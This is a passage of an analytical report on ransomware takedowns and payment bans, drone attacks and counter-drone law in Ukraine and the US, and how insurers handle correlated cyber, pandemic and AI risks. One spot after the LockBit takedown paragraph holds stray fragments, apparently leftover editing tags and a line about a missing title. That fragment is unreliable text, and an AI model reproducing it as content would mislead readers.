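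Victims learned partly from the police that paying does not guarantee deletion. When police took over LockBit's servers in February 2024, they found data from victims who had paid to have it destroyed. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes a leak that year of internal chats from another gang, Silent Ransom Group, which revealed the names of several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret. Proofpoint found that 22 percent of the British organizations that paid faced further demands. Each refusal to pay was a private decision, but the police evidence made it easier to refuse.

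Attackers may respond by returning to encryption, as Coveware predicts, because a company that can't operate has a stronger reason to pay than one that fears embarrassment. The share of attacks that encrypted data rose from 50 to 56 percent in the latest Sophos survey. If the shift continues, working backups will matter more.

### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare processes medical claims in the United States and handles the records of about one in three patients. In February 2024 an affiliate of BlackCat, a rival of LockBit, entered its network with a stolen password through a portal that didn't require two-factor login. Nine days later the affiliate encrypted its systems, including the backups. Pharmacies couldn't check patients' insurance, and many hospitals waited weeks for payments from insurers. UnitedHealth, which owns Change, paid a ransom of $22 million.

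BlackCat's operators kept the entire ransom, including the affiliate's share. They then posted a fake police notice on their site and shut down, according to Dark Reading's *How Law Enforcement's Ransomware Strategies Are Evolving*. The affiliate still had the data, and in April another gang demanded a second ransom for it. The data theft affected about 190 million people, and the attack cost UnitedHealth around $3 billion in 2024.

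Offline backups would have let Change recover its files without the attacker's key, but staff would still have had to check each machine for hidden access before reconnecting it. A company that can clean and restore 100 servers a day needs 20 days to restore 2,000, even with perfect backups. Backups also don't stop thieves from keeping the patient diagnoses they stole. Only measures taken before the theft, such as deleting old records or restricting who can open them, help with that.

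The hospitals could have done even less. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 94 percent of hospitals reported financial damage from the attack and 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care, although the intruder had not entered any of their networks. A hospital could protect itself only by having a second claims processor ready or enough cash to last for weeks. Because so many hospitals relied on one processor, the harm spread much more widely than in an ordinary ransom attack.

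Ransom totals leave out most of this kind of damage. In 2025 an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and caused an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) in economic harm, three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis traced that year. So falling payments don't show that victims are losing less, though they are a good sign for the future because they make the crime less rewarding.

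### How long takedowns last

The operation against LockBit in February 2024 was the most ambitious attempt to break up a ransomware business. Police from about a dozen countries seized its servers, obtained decryption keys and arrested affiliates, and authorities froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, according to Cisco Talos. LockBit had a new leak site running five days later.

text's title, if any. There is none.
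</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Pa, Sekine and colleagues checked LockBit's site every six hours for 532 days and recorded 1,856 victims (*A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle*, 2025). New listings fell sharply after the takedown, then surged in May 2024, partly because LockBit listed old victims again. They fell again after police announced more arrests in October 2024, and kept falling until the study ended in December. Before the takedown, many companies disappeared from the site more than ten days before their deadline, presumably because they had paid. Afterward, nearly all such removals came in the last five days before the deadline, which suggests that victims took the threats less seriously.

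Other counts also show that LockBit shrank. It listed 154 victims in the three months after the takedown, compared with 268 in the same months of 2023, and Intel 471 found that at least 48 of the 154 were repeats. Excluding those repeats, the total was about 60 percent lower than in 2023. *Inside LockBit* cites a fall of almost 80 percent in LockBit's revenue.

Action against ransomware gangs has had mixed results. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues (2024) collected 17 cases in which police, governments or others acted against a gang that was still listing victims. The gang carried on in eight cases, stopped in seven and took a new name in two. Gangs that continued did not list significantly fewer victims afterward, and CL0P listed 66 victims before six arrests in 2021 and 464 after them.

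Some of the before-and-after totals in that study cover very different lengths of time. BlackCat listed 687 victims in the roughly two years before the FBI seized its site in December 2023, and 64 in the 11 weeks between the seizure and the end of the data. Its rate fell only from about 6.5 victims a week to 5.8.

The BlackCat seizure did help victims. The FBI had been inside the gang's systems for months and offered decryption to 500 victims, according to Arete's *Law Enforcement Actions Leave ALPHV/BlackCat Scrambling to Salvage Operations*. But the gang responded by telling affiliates they could now attack hospitals, and the attack on Change Healthcare came two months later. It is not known whether that attack would have happened without the seizure.

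The effects of action against other online crimes often wear off within weeks. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites research that found most botnet takedowns had little effect after six weeks, though those that included a seizure lasted longest. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* examined police action against sites that sell attacks meant to overwhelm a website with traffic. Such attacks fell worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, then recovered in about six weeks.

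LockBit's decline lasted much longer, probably because a ransomware group depends on trust. Affiliates need to believe that the operators will pay them and aren't working with the police, and victims need to believe that payment will buy a working key. *Examining Shocks to Ransomware Groups* (Meurs, 2025) studied 176 groups and found that police action and internal disputes each shortened the life of their leak sites, most of all when a group suffered both.

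But affiliates who leave one gang can join another. SC Media reported that after the 2024 operations, more groups listed about the same number of victims in total. By the third quarter of 2026, no group accounted for more than 6 percent of Coveware's cases. Taking down one group now removes a much smaller part of the problem than it would have in 2023.

### Did refusals or police action reduce payments?

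The timing of the drop suggests that police action contributed to it. Total payments in FinCEN's data fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024, just after the operations against BlackCat and LockBit. Those gangs had collected about $650 million of the $2.1 billion in payments that FinCEN recorded from 2022 to 2024. The number of incidents, nearly all of which involved a payment or an attempt to make one, fell by only 2 percent. It should have fallen more if better backups had persuaded many victims not to pay. The average payment fell from roughly $730,000 to $500,000, which fits the loss of the gangs best able to extract large sums.

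But large companies also have the best backups and advisers. If they were the first to refuse to pay, the biggest payments would have disappeared for that reason too. Coveware attributes much of the 2025 drop in payment size to large companies refusing. In the CL0P campaigns, refusals also spread well before the LockBit operation, even though no police action had removed the threat to those victims.

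Victims' decisions probably best explain why theft without encryption earns attackers so little, and police action probably explains a good part of the sudden fall in 2024. Neither has visibly reduced the number of attacks. The published totals can't separate the two effects, but a study comparing similar companies with and without tested backups over the same months would help.

### Hosting firms, sanctions and payment bans

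Governments have since turned to services that many gangs share. In 2025 the United States and its allies sanctioned Zservers, Aeza and Media Land, companies that rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. In May 2025 an international police operation called Endgame seized servers behind several programs that gangs use to get into networks. Chainalysis considers targeting shared services more promising than pursuing one gang at a time, but says it has not drastically reduced the number of attacks. Sanctions on the gangs themselves came too late in four of the five cases that Meurs and colleagues found, because the gang had already closed or changed its name.

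Britain is also preparing to restrict victims. On December 3, 2026, the government confirmed that it would ban hospitals, schools, local councils and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. Medium and large organizations will have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). The government dropped an earlier plan to make every victim obtain a license before paying, so officials will learn of payments by companies outside the ban only after they are made.

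Each ransom helps the victim who pays it but finances attacks on others, so victims who decide separately will pay too often. A ban on ransom payments addresses this directly. It could change many decisions, since 72 percent of the state and local government bodies in the latest Sophos survey paid, the highest share of any sector. Like the bank refund rule, it does not restrict anyone's access to AI models.

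The ban does the most harm to a hospital that has no working backups and can't treat patients until its systems return. Its benefit depends on whether attackers know which organizations it covers and care that those victims can't pay. A gang that chooses its targets may move on to private companies, which can still pay. An affiliate who buys cheap access in bulk may attack a school anyway, because each attempt costs so little, and the school would then suffer the damage with no option to pay. Organizations covered by the ban would therefore need backups, and practice in restoring them, before it takes effect, and most schools would need public money for this.

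The ban will cover hospitals but not most manufacturers, so researchers could see whether it deters criminals by comparing how often they attack each group. They would need counts from before the ban takes effect. The government plans to put the ban and the reporting duty into the same National Security Bill, and if both start on the same day, those counts will not exist.

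## Battlefield and incident records on drone attacks

A school hit by ransomware can restore its files if it has a good backup, but deaths from an exploding drone are permanent. A small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars, and nearly anyone can learn to fly one. Most of the evidence on how drone attacks succeed and fail comes from Ukraine.

### What AI adds to a cheap drone

The most common small attack drone sends video to a pilot, who steers it into the target by radio. Defenders can jam the link with radio noise. The link also tends to fail by itself just before impact, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings.

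AI guidance covers that last stretch. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a reporter watched a test near Kyiv in which a pilot selected a car and let go of the controls, and the drone followed the moving car by itself. Its onboard computer was trained on combat footage to recognize vehicles and can steer for the last 500 meters of a flight. Dozens of Ukrainian units use this drone model, and Russia has AI-guided drones too. A jammer that reaches only 500 meters can't stop them, but one with a longer range can still break the link before the pilot has chosen a target. Some drones avoid jamming without AI by trailing an optical cable.

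Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. This was not a controlled comparison. If a $500 drone hits 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $100 guidance unit that raises the rate to 75 percent would cut that to $800.

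Guidance of this kind is in regular use, but a person still chooses the target. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported in June that pilots were still flying the drones by hand until the final approach. Armies may not want full autonomy even where it is technically possible. But NPR reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI might take the lead in combat decisions by 2027.

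Software that lets one team direct several drones is less mature. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described a Ukrainian unit that had used it more than 100 times, usually with three drones at a time. If the software becomes able to direct hundreds of drones, the number of trained pilots will no longer limit the size of an attack, much as the supply of skilled labor no longer limits how many companies a hacker can attack at once.

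### Interception over Ukraine

Russia's long-range attacks rely mainly on the Shahed, an Iranian design that flies a programmed route and typically carries about 50 kilograms of explosive. Most estimates put its cost between $20,000 and $50,000. A missile for the American Patriot system costs around $4 million, so Ukraine cannot afford to fire one at every Shahed. It has turned to interceptor drones that ram the attacker and cost a few thousand dollars each. Even if it takes three $3,000 interceptors to bring down a $35,000 Shahed, the defender spends much less than the attacker.

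Interceptor drones worked well in the spring of 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian aircraft by May. Russia then switched to jet-powered drones, which are much harder to catch. It launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine intercepted fell. Ukrainian figures show that this share partly recovered in the following months.

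| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Conventional drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | No figure |
| October | 66% | 89% |
| One week in late November | 77% | 91% |

The September rate comes from Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026), the October rates from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026), and the November rates from Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026). Rates vary from day to day, and on September 30 the air force reported stopping 84 percent of jet drones, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). All these figures come from Ukraine's military, which has a reason to report high rates.

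Better interception rates only modestly reduced the number of drones getting through. Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones in October, and Ukraine destroyed 4,859. Together with the two interception rates, these totals imply that about 3,900 were jet-powered and that about 300 jet-powered drones got past the defenses in an average week. In the late November week, 255 got through, only 15 percent fewer, because Russia had launched more. Some of these drones crash or miss, but the defender has to keep improving just to hold the damage steady. Zelenskyy said that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. At an assumed $100,000 each, that would buy about 330 a day, compared with the 209 Shahed-type drones a day that Russia launched in October.

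A high rate also protects a single target less than it seems to. If 20 drones fly at one refinery and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent.

Little of this defense is decentralized. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* describes a national system of radars, sensors, software, fighter aircraft and interceptors. Ordinary people contribute through a phone app, pointing toward a drone they can see or hear and pressing a button. The system also has shared weak points. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported in October that trouble with Starlink's satellite internet service threatened the recent gains in interception rates.

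### The strike on Russian air bases

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service used 117 small drones to attack several Russian air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Trucks had carried the drones close to the bases, hidden in wooden cabins under roofs that opened by remote control. Pilots steered the drones over Russia's own mobile phone network, and Ukraine said that software could take over if the connection failed.

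Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 Russian aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about ten of those were destroyed. At $2,000 each, the 117 drones would have cost $234,000, far less than a single bomber. Russia no longer builds some of the types of aircraft it lost.

The base defenders were prepared for weapons that cross hundreds of kilometers of watched airspace, and drones launched from nearby gave them almost no time to react. Launching drones from nearby would also work against an airport or a power station in a country at peace. But the operation took a state intelligence service about 18 months to prepare, so it is weak evidence of what a small group could do. The bombers were also parked in the open, where a charge of a few kilograms could wreck them, and concrete hangars would probably have saved many.

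### Airports, cartels and terrorists

A drone can do costly harm without carrying anything. Sightings closed London's Gatwick airport for more than 30 hours in December 2018 and disrupted about 140,000 passengers' journeys. The police never found a culprit. Luxembourg's airport stopped flights on the night of September 18, 2026, after drones appeared nearby. Luxair counted 17 diverted flights and more than 1,800 affected passengers, according to The Brussels Times' *Luxembourg airport suspends flights due to drone activity, including to Brussels* (2026). Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Airport Closes Again Following Drone Sightings* (2026) reported another closure three days later. Russian airports, which are within reach of Ukrainian drones, had a record number of closures, according to Euronews' *The days of safety are over* (2026).

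Delays are reversible, and an airport that closes for a few hours accepts a small, certain loss to avoid a small chance of a crash. But anyone with a hobby drone can force it to close again the next day, and even a mistaken sighting can do the same.

Criminals and terrorists have also killed people with drones. The Islamic State dropped grenades from modified hobby drones in Iraq and Syria. In 2018 two drones carrying explosives exploded near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a speech, injuring several soldiers. Mexico's army counted five attacks with explosive drones in 2020 and 260 in the first eight months of 2023, most of them by drug cartels. In August 2025 an armed group in Colombia used a drone to bring down a police helicopter, killing 13 officers. In November 2024 the FBI arrested a man in Tennessee whom it accused of planning to fly explosives into an electrical substation.

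None of these attacks is known to have needed AI. AI is likely to help such groups hit moving targets and defeat the jammers that police rely on.

### Local harm that grows with each launch

A small drone's blast reaches a few meters and the drone does not copy itself, so one attack does not endanger people in the next town. But the attack is over in minutes, and the deaths are irreversible. If each drone killed one person, 1,000 drones would kill 1,000 people. Reaching Bostrom's threshold for devastation would take over a billion drones, and no small group could buy and launch that many unnoticed.

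Harm spreads well beyond the target when other people depend on it. A few drones can black out a city by destroying a substation's main transformers, and a large replacement transformer may take a year or more to arrive. Officials in Europe worry about attacks that cut power to millions of people, as Russian strikes have often done in Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026).

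### Nets, walls and spare parts

Owners can do the most with fixed defenses. A net held a few meters from a building stops a small drone or makes it explode too far away to do much damage. Ukraine has strung nets over roads and streets near the front, including in the city of Kherson, where Russian pilots hunt civilians with small drones. But nets tear in wind and snow, and they can't stop a Shahed, which carries 50 kilograms of explosive. To protect against Shaheds, Ukraine has built concrete around many transformers, which costs far more than netting.

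Distance protects less against a drone than against a truck bomb, because a drone can fly over a fence. Spreading targets out still helps, since one drone can't destroy two aircraft parked 100 meters apart. Backup generators at hospitals and spare transformers at power companies limit the damage even when an attack succeeds.

These measures work against both AI-guided and hand-flown drones, and nobody needs special permission to train for them. They are affordable for a substation or an ammunition store but not for every school and supermarket, so an attacker who just wants to kill people will choose a place without a net.

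### The danger of shooting back

Active defense means jamming a drone, taking control of it or knocking it down. All three can hurt bystanders. A damaged drone may fall on a crowd with its explosive intact. When Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, a missile that a Polish fighter fired at one of them apparently hit a house. Jamming can interrupt emergency calls or the satellite signals that aircraft use to navigate, and it doesn't stop a drone that has already locked on to its target. In November 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security tested several ways of stopping drones and concentrated on physical interception (Brest, 2026, *DHS tests counter-drone weapons on reservation with focus on kinetic options*).

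American law bars private owners from most active defense. It treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft is a federal crime. In a joint advisory, the Department of Justice (2020) warned stadiums, airports and power companies that jamming, hacking, netting or shooting down a drone could break laws on aircraft sabotage, computer intrusion and satellite interference. Even listening to a drone's radio signals could count as wiretapping. At the time, only four federal departments had authority to stop drones, so local police could not do it either.

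The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on December 18, 2025, exempts trained state and local police from several of these prohibitions, as Fox Rothschild's *Counter drone technology coming to your town* (2026) explains. The table shows the law under the rule that took effect in July 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) summarizes.

| Action in the United States | Private owner | State or local police |
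|---|---|---|
| Watch with cameras or radar | Usually legal, subject to radio and aviation rules | Legal |
| Track a drone by intercepting its signals | May be a crime | Legal after an online course |
| Jam, seize or shoot down a drone | May be a crime | Legal after hands-on FBI training, with advance notice and approved equipment |

A utility can ask the police for help, and Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority* points to signs in the Act that Congress may later give such companies their own authority. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that the wireless industry group CTIA has asked the Federal Communications Commission to reconsider four counter-drone decisions, partly because of their interpretation of jamming.

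European governments also started by expanding the state's powers against drones. In September 2025, Lithuania's parliament made it easier for the army to shoot them down, and the next month Germany's cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police do so. Reuters reported that by October 2026 European governments were considering similar powers for utilities and infrastructure companies.

The best argument for such powers is that guards on site can respond in time. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers the last two kilometers in 72 seconds, so police who are ten minutes away can't help. The main argument against them is that a guard with a minute to decide may bring down a news crew's drone or fire over a busy road. Since late 2025, Ukraine has tried a compromise, letting companies that run critical infrastructure form air-defense teams under the air force's command. This keeps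 the defenders close to the target while one authority knows what is flying.

### Streets and crowds

A street market or parade has no owner to protect it, as a substation does, so the job falls to the police. For the 2026 World Cup, the US government restricted flights over stadiums and fan events. Drone operators who broke the rules faced fines of up to $100,000 (Holland & Knight, 2026). Such rules help the police notice a suspicious drone, but they won't deter someone intent on murder. Federal funding for counter-drone work around the tournament totaled $500 million, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *2026 Safer Skies Act paves the way for drone defense*.

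A large, scheduled event suits this kind of protection. The July rule normally requires police to give notice 30 days before an operation in which they may disable drones, and to submit a plan seven days before. That timetable fits a championship match much better than a vigil organized overnight. Even without these requirements, no country could keep trained teams at every market and school gate.

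Protecting the public in such places therefore depends heavily on stopping attackers before they launch. Controls on explosives help, because a drone without explosives is much less deadly. Drone makers can also help, though the largest, DJI, replaced its software block on flights near American airports with a warning in January 2025. Restricting the most powerful AI models would do little, because the software that steers a drone into a car runs on a computer small enough for the drone to carry.

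## Insurance: what the market will and will not cover

A power company that has put nets around its transformers can still buy insurance against damage from a drone that gets through. Insurers' decisions are useful evidence about threats, because an insurer that misjudges one loses its own money. An insurer will cover a risk without state help only if the losses are measurable, bounded and mostly independent. It can't price losses it can't measure or promise to pay losses larger than its funds. If all its customers suffer losses at once, it has no unaffected customers whose premiums can pay the claims.

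These conditions overlap with the questions about maximum scale, locality and speed of spread. Reversibility matters less to an insurer, which can pay out on irreversible losses such as deaths.

### Ten thousand policies

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each customer has a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a given year. The insurer should expect 100 claims, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, the number of claims typically deviates from 100 by √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, and the total by about $10 million. The total would exceed $130 million less than once in 500 years. An insurer that charges each customer $13,000 can therefore be almost certain of being able to pay every claim.

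Now suppose a single cause strikes all 10,000 customers at once, again with a 1 percent chance each year. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but it now comes from a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion. At $13,000 a policy, the insurer would need 77 years to save that much, and the disaster has a 54 percent chance of happening within that time.

Even a small correlation between customers' losses can expose an insurer to a very large loss. If only a tenth of each customer's risk comes from a shared cause that strikes 1,000 customers at once, the insurer has a 1 percent chance of losing about $1.1 billion in a year, 11 times its average annual loss.

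Insurers cover some correlated losses, such as those from hurricanes, which can wreck a whole coast in a day. They buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, from companies that also cover earthquakes in Japan and floods in Germany. Those disasters rarely happen together, so the reinsurer holds mostly independent risks. It can't spread risk across regions this way for a computer worm or a pandemic that reaches every continent within the same year.

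### Cyber insurance

Ordinary cybercrime meets the conditions fairly well. Cyber insurance typically pays for lost income, repairs and claims by people whose data leaked. In *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era*, Swiss Re expects premiums of $16.4 billion in 2026, about twice the 2020 figure given in Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction*. Prices fell by around 13 percent in 2025 and 5 percent in 2026 because insurers were competing for customers. In the United States, Canada and Britain, payouts cover close to 70 percent of the average cost of an incident at small and medium-sized companies, according to Pain and Romanosky's report for an insurers' association, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2026).

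Growth in the cyber insurance market has slowed to about 5 percent a year since 2022. Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) nevertheless projects that the market will reach about $28 billion by 2030, which would require growth of about 13 percent a year from 2025.

Insurers limit what they will pay. Large American companies buy about $120 million of cover on average, and Swiss Re's records show about ten losses a year above that amount. The attack on Change Healthcare cost the company's owner roughly 25 times as much. Policies also generally exclude failures of power, gas and telecommunications networks, which would affect many of an insurer's customers at once.

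Pain and Romanosky conclude that some cyber risks are "simply uninsurable" because the possible losses are too large or too uncertain. In Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026), the reinsurer's chief cyber underwriter says that most of the risk companies now leave uninsured is insurable. Munich Re would benefit from selling more insurance, but the two views are compatible. Most small companies have no cover even for routine thefts, although insurers would readily sell it to them. No insurer, however, could promise to pay everyone after a global collapse.

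No insurer has experienced such a collapse, so estimates come from models. CyberCube's models include scenarios with a 1-in-200 chance each year that would cost insurers 234 percent of annual premiums, or about $38 billion at the 2026 premium level.

Insurers have passed a small part of this risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money and earn a high interest rate, but lose up to the full amount if a specified disaster occurs. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports that $1.235 billion of the main type of cyber catastrophe bond was outstanding at the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the loss in CyberCube's scenario.

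Investors charge more when they trust the loss models less. On property catastrophe bonds in 2025, they earned a risk premium of about three times the loss the models predicted. On the insurer Beazley's latest cyber bonds, the multiple was between 5.1 and 8.5, down from more than 10 in 2024. The rating agency AM Best thinks better information about the insurers' portfolios may explain much of the drop.

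### NotPetya and acts of war

The NotPetya worm, which spread worldwide from an attack on Ukraine, showed that insurers had unintentionally covered a correlated risk. It infected more than 40,000 machines at the drug company Merck, whose property policies covered "all risks" not specifically excluded, including damage to data and software. The insurers blamed Russia and refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

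The trial judge in Merck's suit over its NotPetya losses noted that insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming common but left the old wording of the war exclusion unchanged, so Merck could reasonably read it as covering only traditional warfare. The New Jersey Appellate Division agreed that the exclusion did not apply in *Merck & Co., Inc. vs. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), with $699 million still in dispute. The state's supreme court took the case, but the parties settled confidentially in January 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The food company Mondelez sued its insurer, Zurich, over a similar refusal to pay more than $100 million, and they settled in 2022 on undisclosed terms.

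Since March 2023, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has required the wording of dedicated cyber policies to address state-backed attacks. Turk (2024), in *State backed cyber attack wordings*, explains that such attacks may be designed to disrupt whole countries. The rules let insurers cover many state-backed attacks but restrict cover for those that are part of a war or that significantly impair a state's functioning.

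Insurers can choose among several war-exclusion wordings, and their choice could decide a case like Merck's. Suppose a court found that a worm like NotPetya had crippled Ukraine but was not part of a war. One permitted wording would exclude all losses, while another would exclude only those inside Ukraine and cover damage in New Jersey. If the court found that the worm was part of a war, neither would cover the losses. Since January 2025, Lloyd's insurers have had to sell any cover for cyberattacks in a conventional war separately and explicitly. To exclude losses, the insurer must also show who launched the attack, which the parties in Merck's case disputed and the trial court did not decide.

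### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 19, 2024, showed that a correlated loss doesn't require an attacker. The company had nearly 24,000 customers, including almost 60 percent of the 500 largest American companies. Each had decided separately to buy better protection, but their machines failed together because they had bought the same product. Airlines canceled or delayed more than 7,000 flights.

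The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost those 500 large American companies about $5.4 billion (Fortune, 2024). *A Closer Look* (2024), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, put insured losses worldwide at $300 million to $1 billion, and CyberCube's estimate went up to $1.5 billion. Even the highest figure is only 28 percent of those companies' losses.

Insurers paid little partly because CrowdStrike issued a fix within about an hour. Policies typically cover lost income only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours, and many companies recovered before then. Nobody stole data or demanded a ransom, so there were few of the legal and investigation costs that follow an attack. A year later, people in the industry called the financial effect negligible but the outage a "close call", according to Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*.

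CyberCube estimated that a loss this large would occur every two to six years. Guy Carpenter estimated that ransomware striking a widely used operating system would cost insurers $600 million to $2 billion, far less than the loss in CyberCube's extreme scenario. The estimates are for different events, but insurers have too little experience of either to know how much money to hold.

### A weakness in shared mathematics

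On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they affect every program that relies on it, however carefully written. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

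An insurer can usually spread its risk by selling to different industries in different countries. But a bank in Brazil and a hospital in Norway with no supplier in common may still depend on the same mathematics. If attackers learned to exploit it before either had switched away from it, both could suffer losses in the same month. An insurer also can't yet tell which customers are exposed, because the announcement named no algorithms.

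The repair is a form of hardening in which each organization has to move its own systems to newer "post-quantum" standards. These standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to finish their move in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. To give others time, they have restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and increased the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop such attacks.

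Laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. Restrictions at two companies can therefore delay an attack, but they protect only the organizations that switch before someone else makes the same discovery.

### Pandemics, terrorism and nuclear accidents

After the SARS outbreak of 2003, many American insurers added virus exclusions to their commercial property policies. When Covid closed businesses in 2020, thousands of owners sued, and most lost, often because courts held that the virus had not physically damaged their property. An industry group estimated that small companies alone were losing more than $250 billion a month. Covering those losses would have used up the capital of all American property and casualty insurers, about $800 billion, in little more than three months. In Britain, where many policies had vaguer wording, the Supreme Court ruled largely for the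 policyholders in 2021.

Insurers do sell some pandemic cover where the amount is limited. The Wimbledon tennis tournament had bought it for years and reportedly collected more than $140 million when it canceled in 2020. Life insurers generally pay for deaths in a pandemic. European rules require them to hold capital against a year in which an extra 1.5 of every 1,000 insured people die. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15 percent of humanity, is 100 times that rate.

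Governments have often stepped in when private insurers withdrew from a risk the economy needed covered. Irish Republican Army bombings in London led Britain to create the terrorism reinsurer Pool Re in 1993, and the attacks of September 11, 2001, led the United States to pass the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act a year later. Nuclear power needed government help from the start. American insurers together could offer only $60 million of coverage per plant in 1957, so Congress added $500 million.

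| Risk | Who pays first | Who pays next | Beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, United States | Each insurer, up to 20 percent of its yearly premiums in the affected lines | The government pays 80 percent and the insurer 20 percent | The law stops payments when total losses reach $100 billion in a year |
| Terrorism, Britain | Each insurer, up to a fixed amount | Pool Re's reserves | The Treasury |
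| Nuclear accident, United States | Private insurance of $500 million per site | All reactor operators together, up to roughly $16 billion | Congress decides |

Congress considered a similar program for pandemics in 2020 but did not pass it. Such a backstop spreads the cost of a disaster but does not make one less likely. For nuclear power, governments pair the backstop with direct control of the technology by licensing every plant and regulating the fuel. Terrorism programs do not come with similar control over dangerous tools, apart from the explosives and weapons that the state already regulates.

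### AI exclusions

Insurers have begun to exclude harm connected with AI from liability policies, which pay what a customer owes to other people. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They exclude various combinations of injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition broad enough to include almost any chatbot or image generator. The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 with an exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to nearly any use of AI, and to a customer's failure to recognize content that someone else made with AI. A director whom shareholders sued for falling for a deepfake might have no cover.

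Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that nobody yet knew how many insurers would adopt these exclusion forms. A lawyer it interviewed expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would keep covering AI at a higher price to attract customers. Lawsuits involving AI rose by 137 percent between 2024 and 2025, but most were over issues such as copyright and privacy, and the exclusions mainly concern AI that the customer uses or sells. We can therefore infer little about catastrophe from them. Swiss Re notes that cyber policies may already pay for some AI-driven incidents and that such claims remain few.

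The exclusions matter for Buterin's proposal to make the users and makers of AI liable for damage. Without insurance, a small company that causes a $50 million loss goes bankrupt and its victims get little. The company also has less reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than it owns.

### When missing or available cover misleads

Insurers' refusal to cover a threat doesn't prove that it is catastrophic. They probably exclude AI risks because they lack the past claims they need to set a price. Laws can also deter insurers. Several large insurers stopped selling new home policies in California in 2023, partly because state rules limited how they could raise prices as wildfire risk grew.

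The availability of cover also doesn't prove that a threat is manageable. Insurers sold liability policies for decades without foreseeing the asbestos claims that nearly ruined Lloyd's in the early 1990s. Cyber insurers could be making a similar mistake, since S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* warns that worsening losses and strong competition could leave policies underpriced. Because an insurer can't lose more than it owns, it may also collect premiums for a disaster so large that it would go bankrupt and leave most claims unpaid.

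Insurance also records only losses that a policyholder can claim, so it leaves out harm to the volunteers who maintain curl or to the public's trust in photographs. A threat can become insurable when defenses improve. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted dozens of insurers because it destroyed some 17,000 buildings at once. Better building rules and fire brigades later kept most fires to a single building, which made the losses nearly independent. An outbreak with a reproduction number below 1 would be easier to insure for the same reason.

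### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Insurers helped bring about that change. They financed Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested the safety of electrical products since 1894, and they published a model building code in 1905. Cyber insurers could have a similar influence by refusing careless customers, charging them more or warning them about new security flaws. Allianz, for example, turned away an airport that lacked two-factor login for remote access.

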